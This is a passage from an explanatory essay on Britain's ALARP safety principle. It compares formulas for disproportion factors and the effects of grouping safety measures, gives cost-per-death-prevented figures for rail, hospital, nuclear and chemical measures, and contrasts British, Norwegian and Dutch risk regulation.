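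One of HSE's specialists has proposed three formulas for the disproportion factor. Goose (2006), in *Gross Disproportion, Step by Step*, was writing in a personal capacity, after heading a group of 25 specialists who advised on the most complex major-hazard sites. The formulas use the QRA's list of possible accidents, with the frequency and death toll of each. The analyst calculates the average number of deaths per accident, the expected number of deaths a year, and the ratio of the worst death toll to the average. Goose converts these into scores for "how bad", "how risky" and "how variable", and combines them:

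factor = (how bad × how risky × how variable) + 3

Under the "integer" formula, each score is 1, 2 or 3. The boundaries are 10 and 100 deaths per accident, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 expected deaths a year, and ratios of 10 and 100. The "suggested" formula replaces these bands with logarithms:

how bad = log₁₀(average deaths per accident)

how risky = log₁₀(100,000 × expected deaths a year)

how variable = log₁₀(worst death toll / average death toll)

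Any score below 1 counts as 1. The "equivalent integer" formula is the same except that it multiplies each logarithm by 4/3.

Goose applies all three to a pair of 80-tonne chlorine tanks, where the worst accident would kill 4,515 people.

| | Value for the tanks | Integer score | Equivalent integer score | Suggested score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per accident | 19.81 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
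| Expected deaths a year | 0.00246 | 3 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Worst death toll / average | 228 | 3 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| **Disproportion factor** | | **21** | **20.3** | **10.3** |

Suppose a measure for the tanks costs £1.5 million and brings a benefit of £100,000, a cost-to-benefit ratio of 15. The operator must install it under the first two formulas but may decline it under the third.

The last two formulas differ only in the multiplier of 4/3. Goose dropped it to produce fewer factors above 10, because HSE's guidance describes such factors as unlikely. The suggested formula is therefore not independent evidence that HSE's range is right. Goose prefers it, but claims no "underlying scientific truth" for any of the three and offers them for debate. He deliberately counts deaths twice, since expected deaths a year already reflect the average death toll. Adding 3 at the end keeps every factor at 4 or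 more, whereas HSE's circular allows 1 or 2 at low risk.

The formulas sometimes agree on what the operator must do. One example is the £1 million measure with a ratio of 5, at a plant where the only accident kills ten people once in 2,000 years. The suggested factor is 5.7 and the equivalent integer factor is 7.8. The integer factor is 6 or 9, because ten deaths falls on a boundary. All of these exceed 5, so the operator must install the measure whichever formula is used.

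The integer formula also depends on how the analyst lists accidents. Suppose the analyst adds small leaks from the chlorine tanks that would hurt nobody but have the same combined frequency as the accidents already listed. The expected deaths and the worst accident stay the same, but the average death toll per accident halves to 9.9. The integer factor then drops from 21 to 12, so the operator may decline the measure with a ratio of 15. The suggested factor changes less, from 10.3 to 9.4.

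HSE's principle that the factor should rise with the risk does not define which of two plants is riskier. A liquefied petroleum gas depot in Goose's paper has almost eight times as many expected deaths a year as the whole chlorine plant, but its worst accident would kill 148 people, while the chlorine plant's would kill 4,515. All three formulas give the chlorine plant the higher factor. A formula based only on expected deaths would give the depot the higher factor.

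### The whole plant or one pipe

The factor also depends on how much of the plant the analyst assesses at once. Goose calculates it for the whole chlorine plant and for its parts, including these:

| Unit assessed | Integer | Equivalent integer | Suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plant | 12 | 19.3 | 12.2 |
| The two chlorine tanks | 21 | 20.3 | 10.3 |
| Road tanker offloading | 12 | 12.5 | 8.4 |
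| Pipework of 25 mm diameter | 5 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The tanks account for about 5% of the plant's accidents but 37% of its expected deaths. Including the more frequent, smaller accidents elsewhere lowers the average number of deaths per accident from 19.81 to 2.52, so the integer factor is lower for the whole plant than for the tanks alone. The suggested formula gives the whole plant the higher factor, because its higher expected deaths and greater variability more than offset the lower average.

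For a measure that protects the 25 mm pipework and costs 8 times its benefit, the part of the plant used to calculate the disproportion factor matters more than the formula. Under all three formulas, the operator may decline the measure if the factor is calculated for the pipework alone, but must install it if the factor is calculated for the whole plant.

Operators could exploit this by dividing a plant into smaller units. Suppose the two tanks contribute equally to the risk and either could cause the worst accident. Assessing them separately halves the expected deaths for each unit and lowers the suggested factor from 10.3 to 9.4. An operator could then refuse to fit a measure with a ratio of 10 to either tank, although it would have to fit the measure to both if it assessed them together.

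### A ratio for dams

Bowles (2003), in *ALARP Evaluation*, adapts HSE's approach for Australian dam owners. He calculates a "disproportionality ratio":

R = (yearly cost − yearly economic losses avoided) / (VPF × deaths prevented a year)

In his example, a dam failure would kill 100 people and cause $300 million of damage. Work costing $3 million would lower the yearly chance of failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000. At an interest rate of 6.75%, the work costs $202,500 a year. Each year it prevents an expected $28,500 of damage and 0.0095 deaths, which are also worth $28,500 at a VPF of $3 million. Subtracting the avoided damage from the yearly cost leaves $174,000, so R is $174,000 / $28,500, or 6.1.

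Bowles judges this result using oral advice, attributed to a former head of HSE, that the factor should be at least 10 at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and at least 3 at 1 in a million. Bowles joins these points with a straight line on a logarithmic scale of risk. The dam's risk starts at 1 in 10,000, so by this standard the owner should do the work. Bowles adds that such decisions should take the ratio into account but not rest on it alone.

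Bowles's line does not depend on how many people a failure would kill. Suppose two dams each have a 1 in a million yearly chance of failure, but one would kill 100 people and the other 10,000. Bowles's line gives a factor of 3 for both. Goose's suggested formula, although he designed it for chemical sites, would give 5 for the first and 15 for the second. Bowles's method still counts the extra deaths once, because preventing more deaths lowers R, but Goose's counts them a second time in the factor.

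How the analyst spreads the cost over time can matter just as much. UKOPA's pipeline examples spread the cost of a measure evenly over 40 years without adding interest. For the dam, this gives a yearly cost of $75,000 and an R of 1.6 instead of 6.1, so the owner must do the work either way. But if the initial chance of failure were 1 in 15,000 and the work removed the same 95% of it, R with interest would be 9.7, just above the 9.4 allowed by Bowles's line, and the owner could decline. Without interest, R would be 2.9 and the owner would have to do the work.

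Bowles also drops the lower tolerability limit. If the dam's initial chance of failure were 1 in 100,000, the same work would have a ratio of about 70, so the owner could decline it without needing a special rule for low risks. A cheap measure, or one that protects a very large population, could still be required.

### One measure at a time or a package

A training exercise in *The ALARA programme* (2012), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), shows how grouping measures can change the result. It teaches ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", the counterpart of ALARP in radiation protection. A group of scaffolders will receive a collective dose of 20 units on a job, where a unit is one millisievert received by one person. The employer can choose option A, option B or both. The French nuclear operator EDF values each unit avoided at €650 for workers whose average yearly dose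 is below 10 millisieverts, as it is here.

| Option | Cost | Units avoided | Benefit | Cost-benefit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €500 | 2 | €1,300 | 0.38 |
| B | €4,000 | 4 | €2,600 | 1.54 |
| A and B | €4,500 | 6 | €3,900 | 1.15 |

The exercise has no disproportion factor. If we add one of 1.3, B fails on its own but passes as part of a package with A, because A's low cost offsets B's high cost. With the package, the employer would pay €1,000 for each unit B avoids, although the test requires at most €845.

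Judging packages this way can lead to inconsistency in the strict sense. Suppose one of two otherwise identical sites installed A last year. That site now considers only B and may decline it, so its workers receive 18 units. The other site considers A and B together and must install both, so its workers receive 14. The site that neglected A, a cheap precaution, therefore has to provide more protection than the site that installed it.

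HSE's rule is to choose the least risky combination whose cost is not grossly disproportionate. Read literally, the rule favours the package. But "cost" could also mean the extra cost of each addition, in which case both sites would stop after A.

The IAEA teaches this second approach under the name of differential cost-benefit analysis. The analyst lists the options from cheapest to most expensive, and divides the extra cost of each step by the extra dose it avoids. The employer takes the most protective option for which this figure does not exceed the agreed value of a unit. Another of the IAEA's examples uses a value of €1,800:

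| Protection | Total cost | Remaining dose | Extra cost per extra unit avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding | Almost nil | 0.77 units | – |
| Shielding and tools | €250 | 0.57 units | €1,250 |
| Decontamination | €550 | 0.37 units | €1,500 |
| Decontamination and tools | €800 | 0.27 units | €2,500 |

The IAEA recommends decontamination alone, since adding the tools would cost €2,500 per extra unit avoided. But compared directly with the almost free shielding, decontamination and tools together avoid 0.5 units for €800, or €1,600 per unit. Together they would therefore pass even without a disproportion factor.

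Stopping at the first step that fails can also give the wrong answer. If the scaffolders' average yearly dose were 12 millisieverts, EDF's value would be €1,300 per unit. Replacing A with B avoids two more units for €3,500, or €1,750 each, so an analyst who stopped there would choose A. But adding B to A avoids four more units for €4,000, or €1,000 each, so the employer should install both. The analyst has to rule out B alone before comparing the steps, because anyone willing to pay for B at these prices would also add A.

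### Measures that affect each other

The benefit of a measure often depends on what else is in place. In the IAEA's example, the tools avoid 0.2 units when the employer uses shielding, but only 0.1 after decontamination. They cost €250 either way, so they pass the test of €1,800 per unit with shielding but fail it after decontamination.

The order of purchase can therefore determine how well the employer protects its workers. If an employer has already bought the tools for €250, adding decontamination would cost €550 and lower the dose from 0.57 to 0.27 units. That is €1,833 per unit, so the employer could decline. An employer that compared every combination at the start would have chosen decontamination and lowered the dose to 0.37 units.

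In *On the importance of systems thinking when using the ALARP principle*, Langdalen, Abrahamsen and Selvik (2020) criticise the common practice of judging measures in isolation. They argue that this can give uncertainty the wrong weight and miss relevant costs and benefits, so companies may overinvest and still gain less safety than they intended.

In his doctoral thesis, *Contributions to risk management* (2020), Langdalen explains that a single project with very uncertain results may justify strong caution, while a company with many projects may reasonably rely on expected values. This is convincing where errors are independent. If a hundred measures are each estimated to prevent 0.1 deaths on average, together they should prevent about ten, even though nobody can predict which of them will save a life. But spreading money over many projects does not remove an error they all share. If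 all hundred estimates come from a model that overstates the benefit by a factor of two, the measures will prevent only about five deaths.

Langdalen notes that another part of the system may offset the benefit of a new measure, and cites research on how taxi drivers adapt to airbags and antilock brakes. Suppose a new control room alarm costs £600,000 and would prevent 0.1 deaths, worth £200,000, giving a cost-benefit ratio of 3. If the extra noise made operators miss other warnings and caused 0.033 deaths, the net benefit would be about £133,000 and the ratio 4.5. With a disproportion factor of 4, the company would have to install the alarm if it ignored the added deaths, but could decline if it counted them.

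Langdalen also argues that money spent on one measure may leave less for others. This argument applies better to a public body with a fixed budget than to a company under British law, which must pay for every measure that passes the test. A company can make the argument more convincingly about a resource it cannot readily buy more of, such as an operator's attention.

Some measures can still be assessed separately despite these interactions. *Are we reasonable about reasonable practicability*, an article from the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), gives the example of measures against noise and falls, which are unlikely to affect each other much. An analyst can usually consider each on its own. But RSSB stresses that the law requires employers to carry out a suitable risk assessment and identify the measures they need, not simply to reduce every risk to ALARP one by one. Menon, Bloomfield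 and Clement (2013), in *Interpreting ALARP*, also examine how misinterpretations of the principle can affect the risk of a whole system, including systems made up of other systems.

### Rules against manipulative grouping

A company can group safety measures either to avoid spending or to justify it. A chemical firm might combine a cheap, effective measure with an extravagant one and reject the package as grossly disproportionate. A utility that can recover its costs from customers might combine the same measures to justify buying the extravagant one.

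A regulator could prevent both tactics by making companies compare every workable combination and choose the one with the lowest total of

cost + F × value of the remaining harm

where F is the disproportion factor. With F equal to 1, this is the method that the IAEA calls cost-benefit analysis. In the scaffolders' exercise, a factor of 1.3 gives a total of €16,900 for doing nothing, €15,710 for A, €17,520 for B and €16,330 for both. The employer should install A. It cannot use B as an excuse to reject A, and A's low cost cannot justify B.

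The rule works only if the list of options is complete. If the employer omits the option of doing only A, the package has the lowest total. To check for such omissions, Bowles suggests that dam owners assess separable parts of a project individually, and each increase in capacity as a separate step. Suppose the first stage of a spillway costs $2 million for a benefit of $1 million, and the second costs $6 million for a benefit of $500,000. The whole project has a cost-benefit ratio of 5.3 and passes at a factor of 10, but the second stage has a ratio of 12 and fails.

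Some measures do work only in combination. A gas detector that triggers a shut-off valve may be useless without the valve, and vice versa. If each costs £500,000 and together they prevent 0.3 deaths, the pair has a ratio of 1.7 at a VPF of £2 million, while each alone has no benefit. A rule that made the company add one device at a time would reject both. The company should therefore be free to list any combination, provided it also lists the parts that could work alone.

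The regulator would also have to decide whether to calculate the factor for Goose's chlorine tanks or for the whole plant, and what level of risk to start from. If a first measure made accidents at the tanks ten times rarer, the suggested factor would fall from 10.3 to 7.3. The operator would have to install a second measure with a ratio of 9 on the remaining risk under the original factor, but could refuse it under the new one. Calculating the factor once, before any of the proposed measures, would remove the incentive to put the cheapest measure first.

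## What different sectors spend to prevent a death

Different sectors appear to spend very different amounts to prevent a death, which suggests that ALARP does not lead duty holders and regulators to consistent spending limits in practice. In *Looking Beyond ALARP*, a paper for the chemical engineers' symposium Hazards XVIII, Kletz (2004) gives rough figures for what each sector pays for every life it saves. He puts the health service lowest, at no more than tens of thousands of pounds. His figure for road engineers is at most about £1 million, while chemical companies pay "many millions" and the nuclear industry's marginal spending reaches "hundreds of millions".

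Kletz cites no source or calculation for this ranking. His figure for roads is close to the £1.2 million (at 2001 prices) that the government was willing to spend to prevent a road death, but that is an official value, not a record of spending. *The extent of regulatory consensus on health and safety expenditure Part 2* (Thomas, Stupples and Alghaffar, 2006) also reports a wide spread, with "very large disparities" among actual schemes, though it found some agreement among the values that regulators recommend.

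### Train protection

The best-documented figures come from the railways. After a crash at Clapham killed 35 people, an official inquiry recommended in 1989 that British Rail install automatic train protection (ATP), which brakes a train if it goes too fast for the track or the signals. British Rail tested ATP in two pilot schemes and advised against fitting it to the whole network. The transport secretary accepted this advice and told Parliament that the accidents ATP would prevent caused only about 3% of deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides, and that other safety spending would probably save more lives (Hansard, 1995).

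*The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) puts the cost of automatic train protection (ATP) at £482 million. The benefits were £25 million for casualties prevented and £32 million for damage and disruption avoided. At the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) used at the time, £784,000, the casualties amount to about 32 deaths, with injuries counted as fractions of a death. Subtracting the £32 million from the cost gives £14.1 million per death prevented. BBC News (1999) also reported a figure of £14 million after a later crash in west London, and Evans still thought then that the decision was correct.

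The railways instead fitted the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which brakes a train only if it approaches certain signals too fast. Evans puts its cost at £550 million, its casualty benefit at £59 million and the avoided damage at £40 million. At a VPF of £1.25 million, the casualty benefit is equivalent to preventing 47 deaths, at £10.8 million each after subtracting the avoided damage. Evans made this appraisal in 2004, after the railways had installed TPWS, but the benefits are a forecast over 20 years. No fatal accident of the kind ATP would prevent happened between installation and early 2012.

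These two decisions are consistent with a single disproportion factor. With avoided damage subtracted from the cost, the cost-benefit ratio is 18 for ATP and 8.6 for TPWS, so a factor of 10 would require the railways to install TPWS but not ATP. But nobody applied that test to TPWS, because Parliament passed regulations that made it compulsory.

The comparison also depends on discounting. The ATP appraisal discounted future benefits at 8% a year, while the TPWS appraisal did not discount them. If ATP's costs all came at the start and its benefits were spread evenly over 20 years, removing the discount would double the deaths prevented to 65 and lower the cost per death prevented to £6.4 million. Raising that figure in line with the increase in the VPF between the two appraisals gives £10.2 million, slightly less than the figure for TPWS. But Evans thinks British Rail underestimated the cost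 of ATP.

After two more fatal crashes, at Southall and Ladbroke Grove, another inquiry recommended a more advanced form of train protection, the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS). An industry report put the cost of an accelerated programme at £75 million per life saved, and the government accepted the case against it (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004, *Evaluating train protection systems*). The US Congress, by contrast, required positive train control, the American version of ATP, in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people. Evans's figures imply that this cost about $165 million per death prevented.

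The cost of preventing a death also varies widely within the railways. *The Toss of a Coin*, a memoir on ABCtales, describes a graph of safety schemes. Most cost less than about £2 million or more than £10 million per life, and only about five fell in between. This is weak evidence, but it is a reason to distrust any single figure for a whole sector.

### Hospital radiation

*Application of ALARP cost-benefit analysis to hospital-based radiation protection* (Kotre, 2022) calculates what hospitals would have to spend under ALARP to prevent a death from radiation-induced cancer. Kotre starts with HSE's value of £1,745,100 for a death, doubles it for cancer, and multiplies by 0.43 because such a cancer takes about 15 years of life, compared with 35 for a typical industrial accident. The result is about £1.5 million.

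His disproportion factor depends on the yearly risk of death, F:

workers: factor = 3 log₁₀(F) + 19

public: factor = 4.5 log₁₀(F) + 28

Both formulas give a factor of 1 at a risk of 1 in a million and 10 at HSE's upper limit. A hospital would therefore have to spend between £1.5 million and £15 million per death prevented. In his examples, however, Kotre uses the risk that a measure removes, not the risk people face beforehand. Splitting a measure for workers into two equal parts therefore lowers the factor by 0.9, although the workers face the same danger.

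The formulas give small budgets for protecting staff. Eliminating the occupational dose of ten cardiologists for five years would prevent 0.0003 deaths, and the hospital would have to spend at most £1,503 on it. In Kotre's example of a room for a computed tomography (CT) scanner, thicker lead in one wall would cost about £500 and lower the dose to each of three people in the next office by 0.2 millisieverts (mSv) a year for seven years. That is £2.4 million per death prevented, which is below the limit of £6 million for workers. With only one worker in the office, the thicker lead would cost £7.1 million per death prevented, and the hospital could decline to install it.

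Kotre also considers how newer CT scanners and better scanning methods reduced patients' doses between 2010 and 2019. He calculates that the country could spend £13.7 billion over seven years, or £22.6 million per scanner, on such a reduction before the cost became grossly disproportionate. A new scanner costs only £0.5 million to £1 million. At his rate of one fatal cancer per 20,000 mSv, the lower doses would prevent about 2,200 deaths, so the new scanners would cost £140,000 to £270,000 per death prevented. But hospitals also replace scanners to get better images and see more patients, so most of that cost is arguably not for safety.

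### Nuclear and chemical plants

Kletz's figure for the nuclear industry is hard to check. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) reports that nuclear companies commonly calculate risks but make little use of CBA for costs. In one case, a reactor's designers added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If this refers to the public limit of 1 mSv a year, each person protected avoids a yearly risk of fatal cancer of 1 in 200 million. The review does not give the cost of the filters. If they cost £1 million and protected 10,000 people for 60 years, they would prevent 0.003 deaths, at a cost of more than £300 million per death prevented. Hundreds of millions of pounds per death is therefore plausible for some nuclear measures, but this does not show that it is typical.

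Spackman summarises the case studies by Thomas, Stupples and Alghaffar, two of which concern the nuclear company BNFL. BNFL built plants to remove radioactive technetium from waste, although they gave "appalling" value for money. It did not adopt options for removing krypton, which were even worse value.

The best figure for chemical plants is Kletz's "many millions". The nearest case in Spackman's summary is a set of controls on petrol vapour at filling stations, which cost about twice what the J-value would justify. That implies roughly £5 million to £7 million per death prevented.

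| Measure | Price base | Cost after savings | Deaths prevented | Cost per death | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATP, Britain | 1994 | £450 million | 32 | £14.1 million | Estimate before ministers rejected it |
| TPWS, Britain | 2002 | £510 million | 47 | £10.8 million | Appraisal after fitting, with forecast benefits |
| Accelerated ERTMS, Britain | About 2002 | Not stated | Not stated | £75 million | Estimate before the government rejected it |
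| Positive train control, US | About 2009 | $13.0 billion | 79 | $165 million | Estimate after Congress required it, before fitting |
| Thicker lead for a CT room | About 2022 | £500 | 0.00021 | £2.4 million | Estimate for a design example |
| Newer CT scanners | About 2022 | £300 million to £600 million | 2,200 | £140,000 to £270,000 | Later estimate from modelled doses |
| Road schemes | 2001 | Not stated | Not stated | £1.2 million | Official value, not spending |
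| Petrol vapour controls | Early 2000s | Not stated | Not stated | £5 million to £7 million | Inferred from Spackman's summary |
| Chemical industry | About 2004 | Not stated | Not stated | "Many millions" | Kletz's rough judgement |
| Nuclear industry | About 2004 | Not stated | Not stated | "Hundreds of millions" | Kletz's rough judgement |

None of these figures is an observed outcome, since nobody can count the accidents that a safety measure has prevented.

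### Why the figures are hard to compare

Some of the figures are averages, while others are marginal, meaning the cost per death prevented of adding a further safety measure. In 1999 the track company Railtrack expected TPWS to prevent about 65% of the accidents caused by trains passing red signals, at about 20% of the cost of ATP. If ATP cost £1 billion and prevented 100 deaths, it would cost £10 million per death prevented. With TPWS already in place, only 35 of those deaths would remain to be prevented, and ATP would cost £29 million for each. This is partly why the figure for ERTMS was so high. Kletz's nuclear figure is also marginal, so it is a poor guide to what the nuclear industry spends on average.

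A measure can also be worth its cost in some places even if it isn't on average. Riddington and colleagues simulated ATP on the line from Paddington to Didcot, west of London. They used a 3% discount rate and valued each prevented death at £2.5 million. ATP's benefits exceeded its costs in 48% of the simulations. The median result was a loss of £0.6 million, but the mean was a gain of £10.8 million because ATP prevented a disaster in a few simulations. Judged by the mean, ATP would pass an ordinary CBA on this line, although it failed one for the whole network. However, Riddington and colleagues chose the line after two serious crashes, so it may not be representative.

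Safety measures prevent injuries and damage as well as deaths. Evans's casualty figures include injuries, so his 47 deaths for TPWS are "equivalent deaths", which combine deaths and injuries. If injuries made up a fifth of the total, TPWS would prevent 38 actual deaths at £13.5 million each. Leaving out the subtraction for avoided damage would also raise the cost, to £11.7 million per equivalent death.

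British Rail excluded catastrophes from its appraisal of ATP because it had no agreed way to quantify them. In the records that Riddington and colleagues used, three of 480 accidents caused the equivalent of ten or more deaths, but they accounted for 29% of the total harm. Leaving out such accidents makes a measure look more expensive per death prevented than it is.

Some regulators also value deaths in large accidents more highly. According to Hansard (2002), HSE valued each death at £2.65 million when it assessed TPWS, broadly equivalent to the £3.46 million (2002–03 prices) that the rail industry used for multiple deaths or risks close to the upper limit. At £3.46 million per death, the cost-benefit ratio for TPWS is 3.1 instead of 8.6. Evans reports that three major British studies found no reason to value a death more highly just because the accident is large.

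The health service is the hardest sector to compare with the others. It judges treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), meaning a year of life in full health. A treatment that costs £30,000 per QALY and gives a patient 20 healthy years costs £600,000 per death averted. Spackman adds that the health service's value for a QALY reflects a limited public budget, while the VPF reflects what people would give up from their own spending, so he expects the health service's value to be lower, though by how much is debatable.

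Finally, analysts tend to study controversial projects. A company that fits a cheap guard because it is good practice has no reason to calculate the guard's cost per death prevented, so the published figures are probably higher than what each sector normally pays.

### How much a rising factor can explain

HSE's own rule should produce some of the spread. If the VPF is the same everywhere and the disproportion factor ranges from 1 to 10, the most that a duty holder must pay to prevent a death can vary tenfold. Thomas and Waddington report in *What is the value of life?* that departments and agencies across government, including the nuclear regulator, use the road VPF as a de facto standard. That VPF was £1.8 million at 2016 prices, so the most a duty holder must pay would range from £1.8 million to £18 million.

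If Kletz's ranking runs from £30,000 per life in the health service to £300 million at nuclear plants, the ratio is 10,000. A tenfold range in the disproportion factor would leave a ratio of 1,000 unexplained, and doubling the VPF for cancer would reduce this to 500. If the health service is excluded, the range runs from roads to nuclear plants, a ratio of about 300, which the factor and the cancer rule together could reduce to 15. They could easily account for the gap between roads and the chemical industry, whether the industry spends £5 million or £10 million per life.

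But this calculation favours the rule too much, because it assumes the nuclear industry has the highest factor. According to the nuclear review, the factor in practice is 10 at the regulator's upper level and 1 at its lower objective. Someone living near a nuclear station usually faces far less risk from it than from traffic. If only individual risk counted, the factor would be close to 1 for the neighbour and close to 10 for the road user, and the unexplained gap would grow from 300 to 3,000. The possibility of a nuclear disaster might justify a higher factor, but HSE has not said how much higher.

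Even a gap of 3,000 would not prove that anyone had applied ALARP inconsistently, because the rule sets a minimum. Suppose a hospital and a power station both have to fit any measure that costs up to £10 million per death prevented. The hospital may find many measures that cost £200,000, while the power station has already fitted the cheaper ones and has only measures at £9 million left. The power station may also choose to spend £100 million per death prevented to protect its reputation, and both would still comply with the rule.

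The individual cases do not prove inconsistency either, because none of them shows a regulator enforcing an expensive measure in one sector and excusing a cheaper one in another where the risk was at least as high. Legislators imposed TPWS and positive train control without relying on the ordinary cost test. The US railroad regulator wrote that Congress had "in effect set its own value" on positive train control. The nuclear review describes an inspector who proposed costly changes to a reactor design, including a ramp that needed a 230-metre structure, but the regulator eventually accepted the original design.

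The spread in spending is better evidence that ALARP is indeterminate. Evans observes that nobody wants to break a safety law, so companies that are unsure what the law requires buy measures that cost far more than their benefits are worth. According to the nuclear review, companies also often add safeguards because they expect this to be easier than arguing with the regulator. How much a company overspends then depends on how cautious its lawyers are and whether customers or taxpayers will cover the bill.

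Evans also questions whether the judges in *Edwards* intended such high spending. The miner's widow had received £984 in compensation, worth about £27,000 at 2009 prices, and Evans supposes that the court had this figure in mind. Ten times that is £270,000, well below the 2009 VPF of £1.59 million. If he is right, a modern CBA with a factor of 1 would require more spending than the court's gross disproportion did. But the judges did not say they were multiplying the widow's compensation, and Asquith spoke of the risk, not the payment.

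### Displacing cheaper ways to save lives

If sectors spend very different amounts to prevent a death, moving money from the expensive sectors to the cheap ones could save more lives. If the health service could save a life for £50,000, the £1 million spent on the measure that prevents 0.1 deaths would save 20 people there. Kletz adds that a few pounds can save a child's life in the poorest countries. HSE answers that such transfers are a matter for government, but Kletz thinks HSE could at least point out the discrepancies.

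HSE is right about most private companies. A chemical company cannot transfer its safety budget to a hospital, so if the law excused it from the £1 million measure, the money would probably go to its shareholders or customers. The company's neighbours would bear the extra risk and no patient would benefit. The displacement argument is therefore a weak reason to relax ALARP for a private company, though it may be a good reason for the government to spend more on health.

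The reply does not work when the duty holder is a hospital. Kletz reports that HSE inspectors found oxygen pipelines in some hospitals that fell short of industrial standards. Staff said the money for repairs would save more lives if spent on patients. HSE did not dispute this, but said the pipelines could not stay as they were indefinitely, and suggested a separate budget for such equipment. A separate budget makes the repairs easier to arrange, but the money still comes from funds that could have paid for treatment. The railways are in a similar position if, as Evans thinks likely, taxpayers bore most of the cost of TPWS through subsidies.

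Kletz is more concerned about measures that reduce one risk and increase another. After an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974, the owners rebuilt the plant with a less hazardous process. The new process needed a raw material that another site made by a process at least as dangerous, so in Kletz's view they had only moved the hazard. The chemical company ICI considered transporting a corrosive concentrate by road instead of a safer dilute solution. Kletz calculated that this would cut the number of journeys enough to prevent one death in an ordinary road accident every 12 years. ICI made the change, although Kletz admits that, strictly speaking, it had not done everything reasonably practicable to prevent injuries from a spill.

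The net effect of a safety measure has to be calculated in each case. Companies inspect rural pipelines by helicopter, which endangers the inspectors, but Kletz reports that the inspections still improve safety overall. Critics of the accelerated ERTMS programme argued that it would cause deaths by shifting passengers to the roads. Evans and a colleague studied a similar measure paid for through higher fares, and found that some passengers would switch to cars but the overall effect on safety would be small.

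Under ALARP, a duty holder has little reason to make such calculations, because it has to reduce only the risks from hazards it controls. The nuclear review cites a dockyard where a delay in safety improvements could affect the safety of submarines at sea. It recommends that the Ministry of Defence oversee risk across all its nuclear programmes, and that the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority do the same for decommissioning. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*, the government is adopting all of the review's recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027.

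## How British, Norwegian and Dutch regulators differ

Britain, Norway and the Netherlands have all required companies to keep a risk below some maximum and then to reduce it further until the cost becomes disproportionate. They differ over who sets the maximum and how far a decision can rest on a calculated risk. Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, compares British and Dutch regulation of major accident hazards and warns that the same numbers may mean different things in the two countries.

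### Who sets the limits

HSE regards a yearly risk of death below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In the 1990s the Dutch government used the same figure as the most risk that an industrial installation could impose on anyone nearby, and considered anything higher intolerable. *Risk is more than just a number* (1996), a report by the Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the government on science, defines the Dutch figure as the chance that a person who spent a year at a particular place near the installation would be killed by it. HSE's upper limit for the public is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher, and HSE calls its limits guidelines. A new Dutch decree on the safety of people around industrial sites was in draft by 2002, so the 1996 figures may not reflect current law.

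In Norway's petroleum industry, companies set most of the risk limits themselves. The regulator is the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), formerly the Petroleum Safety Authority. Under Havtil's *§ 9 Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk*, an operator must set upper limits on risk, called "acceptance criteria", for its personnel, third parties, acute pollution and the loss of main safety functions such as escape routes. According to the Health Council, the Norwegian government stopped imposing numerical limits because a risk analysis can hardly take account of how well a company is organised, and the government wanted to concentrate on that.

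The guidance to Havtil's *§ 11 Risk reduction principles* requires operators to meet their acceptance criteria regardless of cost, even though they set those criteria themselves. It also forbids them to use a calculation of low risk to justify setting aside a specific legal requirement.

The state has kept one numerical limit. According to Heide (2023), *Safety regulation in the oil and gas industry*, a presentation for the regulator, the chance of losing a main safety function must be less than 1 in 10,000 a year for each category of accidental load. Because the limit applies to each category separately, a platform exposed to five categories could have a total chance of losing an escape route of nearly 5 in 10,000 a year and still comply.

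### What companies must do below the limits

Norway's rule for risks below the limit closely resembles ALARP. The operator must reduce risk further "to the extent possible", and must choose the solutions that give the best results unless their costs are "significantly disproportionate" to the risk reduction. Vinnem, Haugen and colleagues (2006), in *ALARP-prosesser*, a review for the Norwegian regulator, point out that these two phrases conflict, because only the second allows for cost. They add that readers may take "significantly disproportionate" as a weaker demand than the British "gross disproportion". Otherwise they find practically no difference between the British and Norwegian requirements to reduce risk.

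The Norwegian rule differs in scope, however. It has no lower limit, so the duty applies to every risk that meets the acceptance criteria. It also covers material assets and the environment (except at onshore plants, where other rules deal with the external environment), whereas Vinnem and colleagues describe British ALARP as covering only personal safety. Norwegian operators who do not know enough about how a solution will affect safety must choose one that reduces this uncertainty. British inspectors also lean towards requiring a measure when uncertainty is large, but Norway has made this a rule.

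The Dutch government required companies to make risks as low as reasonably achievable, even below the limit. The Health Council interprets this to mean that the safest option is best unless its extra cost is disproportionate to the extra reduction in risk. The Council does not say who must prove that a cost is disproportionate, though one of the official questions it lists is whether anyone has adequately demonstrated that a risk is unavoidable.

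In Norway, as in Britain, the company bears the burden of proof. Rimington and colleagues add that a British duty holder must prove its case on the balance of probabilities. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, a personal account by the HSE official Holmes, treats good practice as the minimum whatever the estimated risk. Offshore operators in Britain must also submit a safety case showing that their risks are ALARP, and HSE must accept it. Norway had no equivalent requirement in 2006, only a general duty to document matters important to safety. Vinnem and colleagues conclude that the two countries differ more in practice than in their rules.

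| | Britain | Norway, petroleum industry | Netherlands, 1996–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | HSE | The operator, with one exception | The government |
| Do they bind? | Guidelines, though HSE normally treats a higher risk as unacceptable | Yes, regardless of cost | Yes, for people outside the site |
| Duty below the upper limit | Reduce until cost is grossly disproportionate | Reduce until cost is significantly disproportionate | As low as reasonably achievable |
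| Lower limit | 1 in a million, though the legal duty continues | None | None described |
| Burden of proof | Duty holder | Operator | Not clearly assigned |
| Intended use of QRA | An aid to judgement | To understand and reduce risk | To test the risk against the limit |

### How much a calculated risk can settle

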